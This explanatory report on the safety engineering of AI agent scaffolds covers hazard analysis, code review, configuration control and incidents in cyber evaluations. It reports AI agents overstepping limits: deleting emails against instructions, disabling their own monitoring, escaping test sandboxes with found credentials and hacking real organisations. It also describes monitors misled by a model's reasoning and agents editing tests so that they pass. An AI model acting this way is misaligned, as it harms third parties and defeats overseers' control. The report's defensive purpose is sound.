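- The deployment script runs only if it finds an approval for that exact version, which the developer can create and the agent cannot.
- The developer can stop the agent from any device, by a route that does not depend on the model reading a message.

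### How often agents lose such a rule

Something close to this example happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and not to act until told to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Yue sent three orders to stop from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

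Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation also comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one and had not worked that part out.

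*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by giving an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of rule in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. The agent therefore often behaved well without the rule, but not reliably.

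Experiments also show that storing rules separately preserves them better than asking the summariser to keep them. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of rules with a separate store, against 17% with ordinary compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explicitly prompted the summariser to preserve rules, but the first summary still dropped about one of three rules on average.

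A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Restoring the rule worked better in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026). Across seven models, compaction raised rule violations from 0% to 30%, and adding the rule back reduced them to 0%. The results may differ because the inbox agent used a single open model. For an action as serious as deployment, this disagreement is reason enough for the script to check the approval itself.

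Chen's results also support a detailed inventory. Rules survived compaction when they were in the system message, which many scaffolds preserve, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. One model broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with another model's. A team that switches to a cheaper summariser could therefore disable a protection without changing the agent's main model.

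### Systems methods applied to an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent used internally at a generic AI company. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. The paper models the company from public documents and assumes that it already has monitoring, code review and some sandboxing.

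The STPA covered six losses and eight hazards, such as safeguards that do not match what the model can do. Its control structure has three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. The analysis derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. A language model then helped generate about 250 scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions, and another instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 types.

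In many of these scenarios, nothing in the system breaks. For example, the safety team might shut the agent down too late because an alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. The public documents put the delay before human review at about 30 minutes, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A faster approval procedure would help, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that timing problems could be especially hard to overcome where AI acts faster than its human controllers.

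System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a method for checking a written plan for gaps, identified responsibilities that the companies' published documents don't assign to anyone. The documents describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who keeps the underlying rules up to date. They name someone who can allow early internal use of a model, but nobody who can pause or restrict it. The companies may well have people in these roles without disclosing it.

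The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in daily work can combine. For example, staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review more code changes in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken every layer of protection.

These findings are possible faults that still need investigation. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, and they expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams. Their STPA also treats the agent as a single controller. To find a fault like the lost deployment rule, a scaffold team would have to split up that controller and show the memory component, permission check and sandbox separately in the diagram.

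### Grading parts by consequence

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards, because estimating likelihood requires data that companies have not published. A scaffold team can still rank hazards by consequence. Every entry in an STPA traces back to a loss, so the *STPA Handbook* suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to.

Aviation grades software in a similar way. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in airliners, a component's level depends on the worst result of its failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. IEC 61508 grades each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises, from 1 to 4 by how much it must reduce risk. For a function in continuous use, level 4 means less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. No scaffold team could demonstrate that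 rate, but teams can use the grading without the numerical targets. Even IEC 61508 relies on stricter development methods for software rather than measured failure rates.

For the online shop, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | Worst result of a fault | Parts of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious harm, with no other protection in the way | Check on deployment approvals, storage of the deployment key, emergency stop |
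| B | Serious harm if another protection also fails | Permission check for other commands, sandbox settings, memory component |
| C | Lost work or money that the shop can recover | Retries, spending limits, choice of files to read |
| D | Inconvenience | Menus, colours, progress messages |

The memory component's grade depends on the design around it. If the deployment script runs for anyone who calls it, the rule in the context is the only protection, so the memory component belongs in grade A. If the script checks for an approval, losing that rule leads only to a refused deployment. Aviation gives limited credit for this kind of independence by allowing two separate components at level B where a single one would need level A.

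The highest grade should contain little code, partly because checking it takes so much work. Both standards require developers to apply the highest grade in a system to all its software, unless they can show that the parts are separate. If a fault in a menu could overwrite the approval record, the menu is grade A as well. Without that separation, developers of a scaffold the size of Codex might have to check a million lines to grade A requirements.

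A small core is also easier to check completely. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", a piece of code that every request must pass through, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to analyse and test in full. A permission check that tries to recognise dangerous shell commands, like the one in Hermes, does not stay small, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. The agent might also bypass the deployment script by sending code to a server that publishes it automatically.

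The shop could instead keep the deployment key in a small program outside the agent's sandbox and require every deployment to use that key. The program would accept one kind of request, to deploy a named version, and check whether the developer had approved that version. It would not need to parse the agent's shell commands, because none of them could deploy anything without the key.

Doshi and colleagues designed similar protection for an agent that reschedules meetings. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the reason to a colleague. They used an adapted form of STPA to derive a privacy requirement, then turned it into a rule for software outside the model: an email may not contain information that is private from its recipient. They tested the design, but not a working product, with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence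 of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the design without such rules and found none once they were added. They consider narrow agents more feasible to secure than general ones. For a general coding agent, a small core could enforce a few rules about deployments or payments, but it could not ensure that the code the agent writes is safe.

### Bugs that seem to affect only quality

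Most scaffold bugs probably at worst lower the quality of an agent's work, as the regressions in Claude Code did. Grading allows for this, since most code will get a low grade and need only ordinary checks. But the same fault can be trivial in one session and serious in another, as when a memory component drops "use British spelling" in the first and "never deploy without asking" in the second.

Quality measurements can miss the serious cases. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, probably because an agent can work out what it was building from the files it has written, whereas a prohibition usually leaves no trace in them. In the same study's benchmark runs, compacting more often barely changed the scores of two models,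 even though rules were disappearing from the summaries.

### Better models and thinner scaffolds

Better models may need less software around them. mini-SWE-agent solves most of its benchmark's tasks with very little code, and newer models appear to write safer summaries during compaction. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, dropped an average of 2.73 of three rules per compaction, while GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Longer context windows also postpone compaction. A smaller scaffold would help safety in one respect, because reviewers could read more of it.

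However, the code that better models make unnecessary mostly helps them do the task. An approval check is for when the model is wrong or has never seen the rule. Training is a poor substitute for local rules, because even a capable model cannot know that a particular developer wants to approve every deployment unless that rule is in its context. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules particular to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not destroying a live database. Users also tend to give better models longer jobs and wider access, so a rare mistake can do more damage.

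Upgrading the model can also create a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. A team should therefore revisit its hazard analysis and grades whenever it changes the model, even if the scaffold hasn't changed.

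## Reviewing scaffold code

Once a team has graded the parts of its scaffold, people have to read the highest-graded ones closely. Most software companies do this in code review. A programmer proposes a change (many teams call this a pull request), and a tool shows the old and new lines side by side. At least one colleague comments on the change and approves it before it becomes part of the product. Research on how programmers read code suggests that everyday review does more to tidy code than to find serious faults.

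### What reviewers notice

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers across 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, about half as many as suggested cleaner or more readable code. Most of these defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Only five comments were about security.

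These counts don't show how many defects the reviewers missed, and many of the changes may have contained none. The interviews are more concerning, because one senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and overlook security problems in the same code. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as requiring more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

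A change to a permission check therefore needs a reviewer who already knows that check. On a small team, the only such person may be the one who wrote the change, which leaves nobody suitable to review it.

Gaining that knowledge is slow. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) tracked the computer use of 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers spent 58% of their time understanding code and documents, 24% navigating between them and 5% editing. Software inferred these activities from mouse and keyboard events, so the exact shares depend on its rules, but the results closely matched the labels that two developers gave their own work by hand.

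Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of these sessions, uninformative names to 38% and very long classes or methods to 32%. One developer looking for a bug needed half an hour to understand a single class of over 2,000 lines. Scaffold teams can act on this without much effort. For example, if a permission check denies a request whenever the reviewing model times out, a one-line comment explaining why will save later reviewers time. It may also stop a colleague from removing the denial because it looks like a bug.

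### How fast people can read code

Reviewers find fewer defects when they hurry. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a training method in which developers review their own work. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

The largest industrial study supports a faster pace. Over ten months, 50 developers at the network equipment company Cisco did 2,500 reviews of a conferencing product. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, ideally no more than 200 lines in one review, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Above 1,000 lines an hour, according to the article, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code. The company that sold Cisco its review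 tool did the analysis. The study's measure of success, defects found per thousand lines, could also drop in large changes because they contain more repetitive code. Still, the advice to go slowly agrees with Kemerer and Paulk, who used quite different data.

Line count is good enough for a rough estimate of how hard code is to understand. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) reports that method length correlates strongly with earlier measures of that difficulty. Line count is still a crude measure, since ten lines of shell parsing can take longer to understand than a hundred lines of menu text.

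If two readers each find half the defects, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they would find three quarters. The real gain from a second reader is probably smaller, because subtle defects are hard for both to see.

### A fault in a line nobody changed

Some defects are nearly invisible in review, however slowly people read. Suppose a scaffold's permission check can return "allow" or "deny", and the code that runs commands goes ahead unless the answer is "deny". An engineer adds a third answer, "ask", for commands that the user should confirm. The review tool shows about twenty new lines, all correct. It doesn't show the line that runs everything except "deny", because that line is in another file and nobody changed it. The scaffold now runs every command that the user should confirm, without asking.

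A strict compiler can catch this mistake if programmers configure it to require that the code handle every possible answer separately. It can't help when components communicate through text, as they often do in a scaffold. For example, one component might record the user's approval as a message in the conversation history, and another might shorten old messages to save space. Neither file refers to the other, and the two interact only when the scaffold assembles the context, so an engineer could change the shortening rule, pass every check and erase the approvals. A memory bug in Claude Code got past several reviews before it reached users.

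For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers, then checked their findings with a survey. They argue that understanding a whole system is a separate activity from understanding code. In the example above, a reviewer could explain each of the twenty new lines correctly and still not know what the change does to the scaffold.

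This complicates the usual advice to keep changes small. A small change is easier to read but shows less of the system, and an engineer who splits one large change into five may spread a fault across reviews by five people. Small changes are still worth making, as long as reviewers also see the surrounding code.

### Reading half a million lines

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine release of Claude Code. The file pointed to an archive of the product's source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. Within hours, outsiders had copied the code and begun to analyse it. The leak therefore gives an unusually good idea of how much code a reviewer of a commercial scaffold would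 have to read.

Published line counts for the leaked Claude Code source differ by a factor of almost four. *The Claude Code leak in four charts* (2026) gives 512,664 lines in 1,884 files. *Inside Claude Code* reports over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reports about 500,000 lines. But *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives 163,318 lines, and *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code* gives about 132,000 lines in 1,897 files.

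The highest and lowest counts cover almost the same number of files, so the difference probably lies in how people counted the lines. Some counting tools leave out blank lines and comments, but these would have to make up about three quarters of the code to explain the whole gap. Someone may also have copied only the last of several totals, because one common counting method splits a long list of files into batches and prints a separate total for each. Neither of the low counts comes with a method. The count of 512,664 is more credible because its author states which version and file types it covers.

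| Code | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Claude Code, high count | 512,000 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| All of Claude Code, low count | 132,000 | 330 | 660 |
| Check on shell commands | 2,592 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Classifier that approves or blocks actions | 1,495 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 1,280 hours to read the code once, or 32 working weeks of 40 hours. Nobody can read that closely for eight hours a day. At a more realistic three hours, the job would take over 420 working days, and by then Anthropic would have replaced much of the code. Even the low count implies 330 hours. On either count, there is probably no reviewer who has read the whole scaffold, so a company can't rely on having one.

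The two protective components in the table, by contrast, are small enough to read in full. *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code* gives their sizes and describes one as a file that compares every shell command with known attack patterns, and the other as a classifier that assesses actions in two stages. Together they total about 4,100 lines, which one person could read at the slower speed in roughly 20 hours. Two people could each read all of it within two weeks and still have most of their time for other work.

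The full set of safety-critical code is certainly larger. According to *Inside Claude Code*, each of more than 40 tools has its own module and permission gate. A complete review would also have to cover the sandbox settings, the memory component and the code that connects these parts. Unreleased features make the work harder. Axios reports dozens of switches for features that appeared complete but that Anthropic had not yet released, and a reviewer has to find out whether the code behind each switch can run in the product.

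Outside readers were surprised by the amount of protective code. *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code* calls the program "more paranoid than expected". That is some evidence that Anthropic's engineers took dangerous commands seriously, but the amount of code is weak evidence of whether it works. Each extra pattern in a check of almost 2,600 lines is also one more thing a reviewer can get wrong. A small program that guards a deployment key, like the one for the online shop, would need far less reading.

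### When AI writes the code and reviews it

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence of how AI-written code affects review, though at an ordinary, mid-sized software company. The study followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

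The company reached its goal, but review did not keep up. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that people commented on still rose by roughly two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and approved twice as many changes as before without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but if reviewers had read all the extra changes as carefully as the old ones, their comments would probably have increased too.

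He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures are especially weak evidence about a scaffold's guards, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a broken guard can go unnoticed for a long time.

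The company may also differ from an AI lab. Its unlimited access to AI tools and many new code repositories favoured AI-written code, but nothing suggests that its reviewers were protecting anything like a sandbox. A lab could reserve its human reviewers for sandboxes and similar code, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the labs do this.

AI reviewers could take on some of this work. They don't tire after an hour, and they can look up every place that uses a changed function, a step people often skip. They could also handle comments on style and readability, the largest group of review comments at Microsoft, which would give people more time to check logic. But there is little evidence on how many defects they find, and researchers are only beginning to evaluate them (He et al.).

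Until better evidence arrives, a team should treat an AI review of a guard as an extra check and still require people to approve the change. A model that gets a rule wrong when writing a change may make the same mistake when reviewing it. An AI author can also easily revise and resubmit its work many times, and with enough attempts a faulty version may get past a reviewer that usually catches the fault.

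AI help may also leave fewer people able to review code well. He and colleagues cite *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of the code and their ownership of it. They also cite a controlled experiment in which Borg and colleagues found that code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain. The two findings are compatible, because code can be readable even if the person who submitted it hardly read it. At Microsoft, the most useful review comments came from people who already knew the files. Programmers used to gain much of that knowledge by writing the files. If agents write the permission check from now on, a team could lose its experts on that code even if nobody leaves.

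OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents doing routine work had weakened safety-monitoring code, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A team therefore can't safely skip reviewing a change just because the task behind it sounds harmless.

### Rules for changing critical code

No team can read all its code at 200 lines an hour, so the review rules should depend on the code's grade in the hazard analysis. The limits below are one reasonable choice, based on the studies of reading speed.

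| Grade | Who approves a change | Largest change | Who may alter its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two people, at least one of them an owner | 200 lines | Only the tests' own owner, in a separate change |
| B | One owner, after an AI review | 400 lines | Only the tests' own owner, in a separate change |
| C | One person, after an AI review | No fixed limit | The author, if the reviewer agrees |
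| D | An AI review is enough | No fixed limit | The author |

**Owners.** Every file in grades A and B needs at least two named owners, so that one can review the other's work. Owners should be people, because they must be able to explain the code to a colleague and answer for it after an accident. Common code-hosting services let a team list the owners of each file and block any change that an owner hasn't approved. The list and the settings that enforce it belong in grade A, since anyone who can edit them without review can remove the requirement. Monitoring code also needs owners, even if it is in a different repository from the scaffold.

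Naming an owner for a component isn't enough if agents write all of its code. The owner should also read the whole component, perhaps twice a year. For the two Claude Code components in the table, each reading would take the owner about 20 hours.

**Approvals.** Whoever instructs an agent to write a change counts as its author and can't also approve it. Agents must not have accounts with approval rights. Any edit after approval, even a spelling correction, voids the approval, because otherwise the version that ships may differ from the one reviewers read.

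A second approval adds little if each reviewer assumes the other has read the code, so it helps to give them different jobs. One reads the changed component line by line. The other follows a single request through the scaffold, from the model's reply to the finished action, and looks at every component it passes through. In the example with the new answer "ask", this second reviewer would have had a good chance of reaching the faulty line. Both should write a sentence or two about what they checked, which also prevents approvals without comment.

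Requiring two approvals will sometimes delay an urgent repair. A team can allow one owner to approve an emergency change alone if a second owner reads it within a day. The team should count these exceptions, since a team that makes an exception every week has in practice gone back to a single approval.

**Neighbouring code.** Along with the changed lines, reviewers of grades A and B should receive:

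- every place in the scaffold that calls the changed function or uses its result;
- any component that reads or rewrites text the changed code puts into the context;
- the entry in the hazard analysis that explains what the code is supposed to prevent.

Ordinary programming tools can find the callers automatically but not the connections through text, so the team has to record those connections in its inventory of the scaffold. An AI reviewer could suggest any that are missing, which is probably a better use for it than judging the whole change.

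**The author's explanation.** In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. To check whether the notes had made reviewers less critical, the analysts read 300 such reviews. They found reviewers who argued with the notes and looked well beyond them, and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code. If so, a summary written by the agent that produced the change won't have the same effect. The person who submits the change should write the explanation, which also shows reviewers whether that person understands the change.

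**Tests.** An automated test of a guard might send it a forbidden command and confirm that the guard blocks it. Such a test offers little protection if the author of a change can edit it in the same change. An agent told to make all tests pass may find it easier to alter the test than to repair the guard, and a tired engineer may do the same. The tests for grades A and B should therefore have an owner who did not write the change. When the team wants a guard to behave differently, that owner first changes the test in a separate review and gives a reason. The system that runs the tests needs the same protection, because an author could otherwise switch off a test instead of editing it.

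These rules take less reviewer time than they may seem to. Suppose a team makes 500 changes a week and ten of them touch grade A. He and colleagues found a median change size of 61 lines by April 2026, so the ten changes would come to about 610 lines. If each reviewer also reads four times as much neighbouring code, two reviewers working at 200 lines an hour would need about 30 hours a week between them, which is less than one full-time job. Reviewing all 500 changes the same way would take about 38 full-time engineers.

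## Controlling configuration

A company can review its permission check thoroughly and still lose the protection when someone changes one setting. Wrong settings commonly cause problems in ordinary software too. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems made up 27% of technical support cases at one major US storage company.

### Errors that stay hidden

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four widely used open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70% to 85.5% of the errors were mistakes in the value of a parameter, such as a number or a file path. A simple checker could have rejected 38% to 54% of these mistakes because the value clearly broke a rule. The other values were legal but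 wrong. In 12% to 30% of the parameter mistakes, two settings contradicted each other. Between 22% and 57% of all the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system, sometimes on another machine.

A scaffold can have any of these errors. It might reject a misspelt option in its sandbox settings but accept a correctly spelt list of writable folders that includes one it shouldn't. Its network setting might be right while a firewall on another machine lets through traffic it should block, which no check of the scaffold's own files would find.

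People can notice and fix a wrong setting that causes trouble as soon as a program starts, but some wrong settings have no effect until the program needs them. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call these latent configuration errors. For example, Squid, a widely used web proxy, has a setting for the location of a helper program that it used only when it rotated its logs, and on one system that location didn't exist. Squid started normally and ran for days, then hung for more than seven hours, and finding the cause took 48 hours. At a US storage company, latent errors made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the high-severity ones.

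Xu and colleagues then read the source code of six mature systems, looking only at settings for reliability features such as backup, recovery and error handling. Between 14% and 93% of these settings, depending on the system, had no dedicated check at startup. In HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, 41 of 44 had none.

Errors in a scaffold's safety settings, like faults in the guards they control, are mostly latent. Xu and colleagues built a tool, PCheck, that finds the instructions that will eventually use a setting, runs a safe copy of them at startup and reports any error. It caught over 75% of 58 real latent errors. A scaffold could similarly test its guards at startup by sending its own permission check a command that the check must refuse, and shutting down if the check allows it.

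A rehearsal would still pass a setting that causes no errors but makes the system perform badly. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) studies valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow. Similarly, lowering the default reasoning effort in Claude Code made its answers worse without causing any error.

### Thousands of changes a day

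By 2015, thousands of Facebook engineers were making thousands of changes a day to the site's configuration. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes the tools the company built to manage these changes. Engineers write settings as short programs, which generate the files that the servers read. According to *Python as a configuration language* (Pérez, 2016), these programs are written in Python, and a schema, a formal list of the permitted fields and their types, catches invalid results. Colleagues review each change as they would review code. The change then goes through automated tests, followed by a trial on a small number of servers.

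Xu and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were "obvious" ones, such as typos. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that checking values alone cannot catch a correct value that makes the code fail, so they test new values together with the code that uses them. Such tools protect only the changes they cover. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account from inside Facebook (now Meta), describes several years of work to extend one protection to more changes.

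Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025. According to the company's post-mortem, after engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query that built a configuration file for its bot detector began returning duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The software that read the file could handle only 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers initially suspected an attack. Websites began returning errors at about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare had everything working again at 17:06.

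Cloudflare's own systems generated the bad file, so nobody was in a position to review it. The company's remedies included checking such files as strictly as it checks input from customers. Scaffolds also read a lot of configuration that no person wrote for them, such as tool descriptions from outside servers and feature switches that the vendor sets remotely. A scaffold that receives a malformed list of forbidden commands should keep using the last good list or stop. If it ignored the file and kept running, users would see no outage even though the agent was running without those restrictions.

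### The test machines that were online

AI companies measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs such exercises for several AI companies. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some of these exercises had been connected to the real internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Some models found the connection, treated the internet as part of the exercise and got into the systems of real organisations.

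Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic investigated, prompted by OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic started on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

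That count was too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these runs included a fourth incident, from January. At least one environment had therefore been online six months before anyone noticed. The total rose to seven runs, and Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

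The fault also affected Anthropic's competitors, because they used the same supplier. The OpenAI model that broke into a real website was working on one of Irregular's exercises. According to OpenAI, which learned of the case from Irregular on 29 July, the model had also been told it was offline, and the name of its fictional target matched a real domain. Meta reported a similar case, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Other evaluators searched their own records, and by the end of August an initial scan by METR (2026) had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations.

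Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the partner's account. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name isn't in use, but it missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions included the correct internal addresses of the simulated target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It has since promised to document each exercise's set-up more clearly, monitor logs better and check each environment afresh before every run. A source told Semafor that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process.

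Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular gave three incompatible explanations for the name clash: a failed check, an obscure domain and the possibility that someone registered the domain later. Re-checking names before each run would directly address only the last. He also objected that Irregular's account has no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for verifying them. Irregular does not explain which network setting was wrong or when the error was introduced, although a version history of the environment should show both.

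### What a sample of transcripts would have missed

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a reasonable way to find common problems, but it was very unlikely to find this one.

Suppose a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random. Each of the six runs had a chance of 1,000 in 141,006, or about 0.7%, of being in the sample. The chance of catching at least one is

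1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4.2%.

For an even chance, the reviewer would have needed about 15,400 transcripts, and for a 95% chance about 55,000. These figures also assume that the reviewer would recognise the problem. In a hacking exercise, nearly every transcript is full of suspicious activity, and the relevant part might come hundreds of steps in. The January run was even harder to find because the first search had overlooked the whole set of transcripts that contained it.

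A connection test checks for the fault directly. A short script on the test machine tries to reach a few outside addresses, and the run does not start if any of them responds. The result doesn't depend on what the model does later, so the test would also have failed in the many runs where the connection was open but no model used it. A single failure would have exposed the misconfiguration, possibly in January.

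The script should run from every machine the agent can reach during the task and use any credentials the agent can find there. Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, according to Anthropic's September assessment, and a test from the model's own starting machine might have passed. The script should also try indirect routes, such as package services, because OpenAI's models escaped through one in July. Even a thorough test can't rule out an escape through an unknown flaw.

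### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been told they were offline and had behaved accordingly. By 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models appeared to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, the company withdrew part of its first account because it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

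Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from its incident, one at a time, and the copies labelled 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned this possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a tool result included a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

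A true statement in the prompt might not have been enough either. In other replays, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic trusts replays less than reading transcripts directly, because the results depend on details of the set-up. But the decline is steep enough that a team should both state limits in the prompt and enforce them in the network.

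The belief that nothing was real also affected the monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its internal monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor of test environments should therefore rely on measurements of the network rather than on the agent's claims about it.

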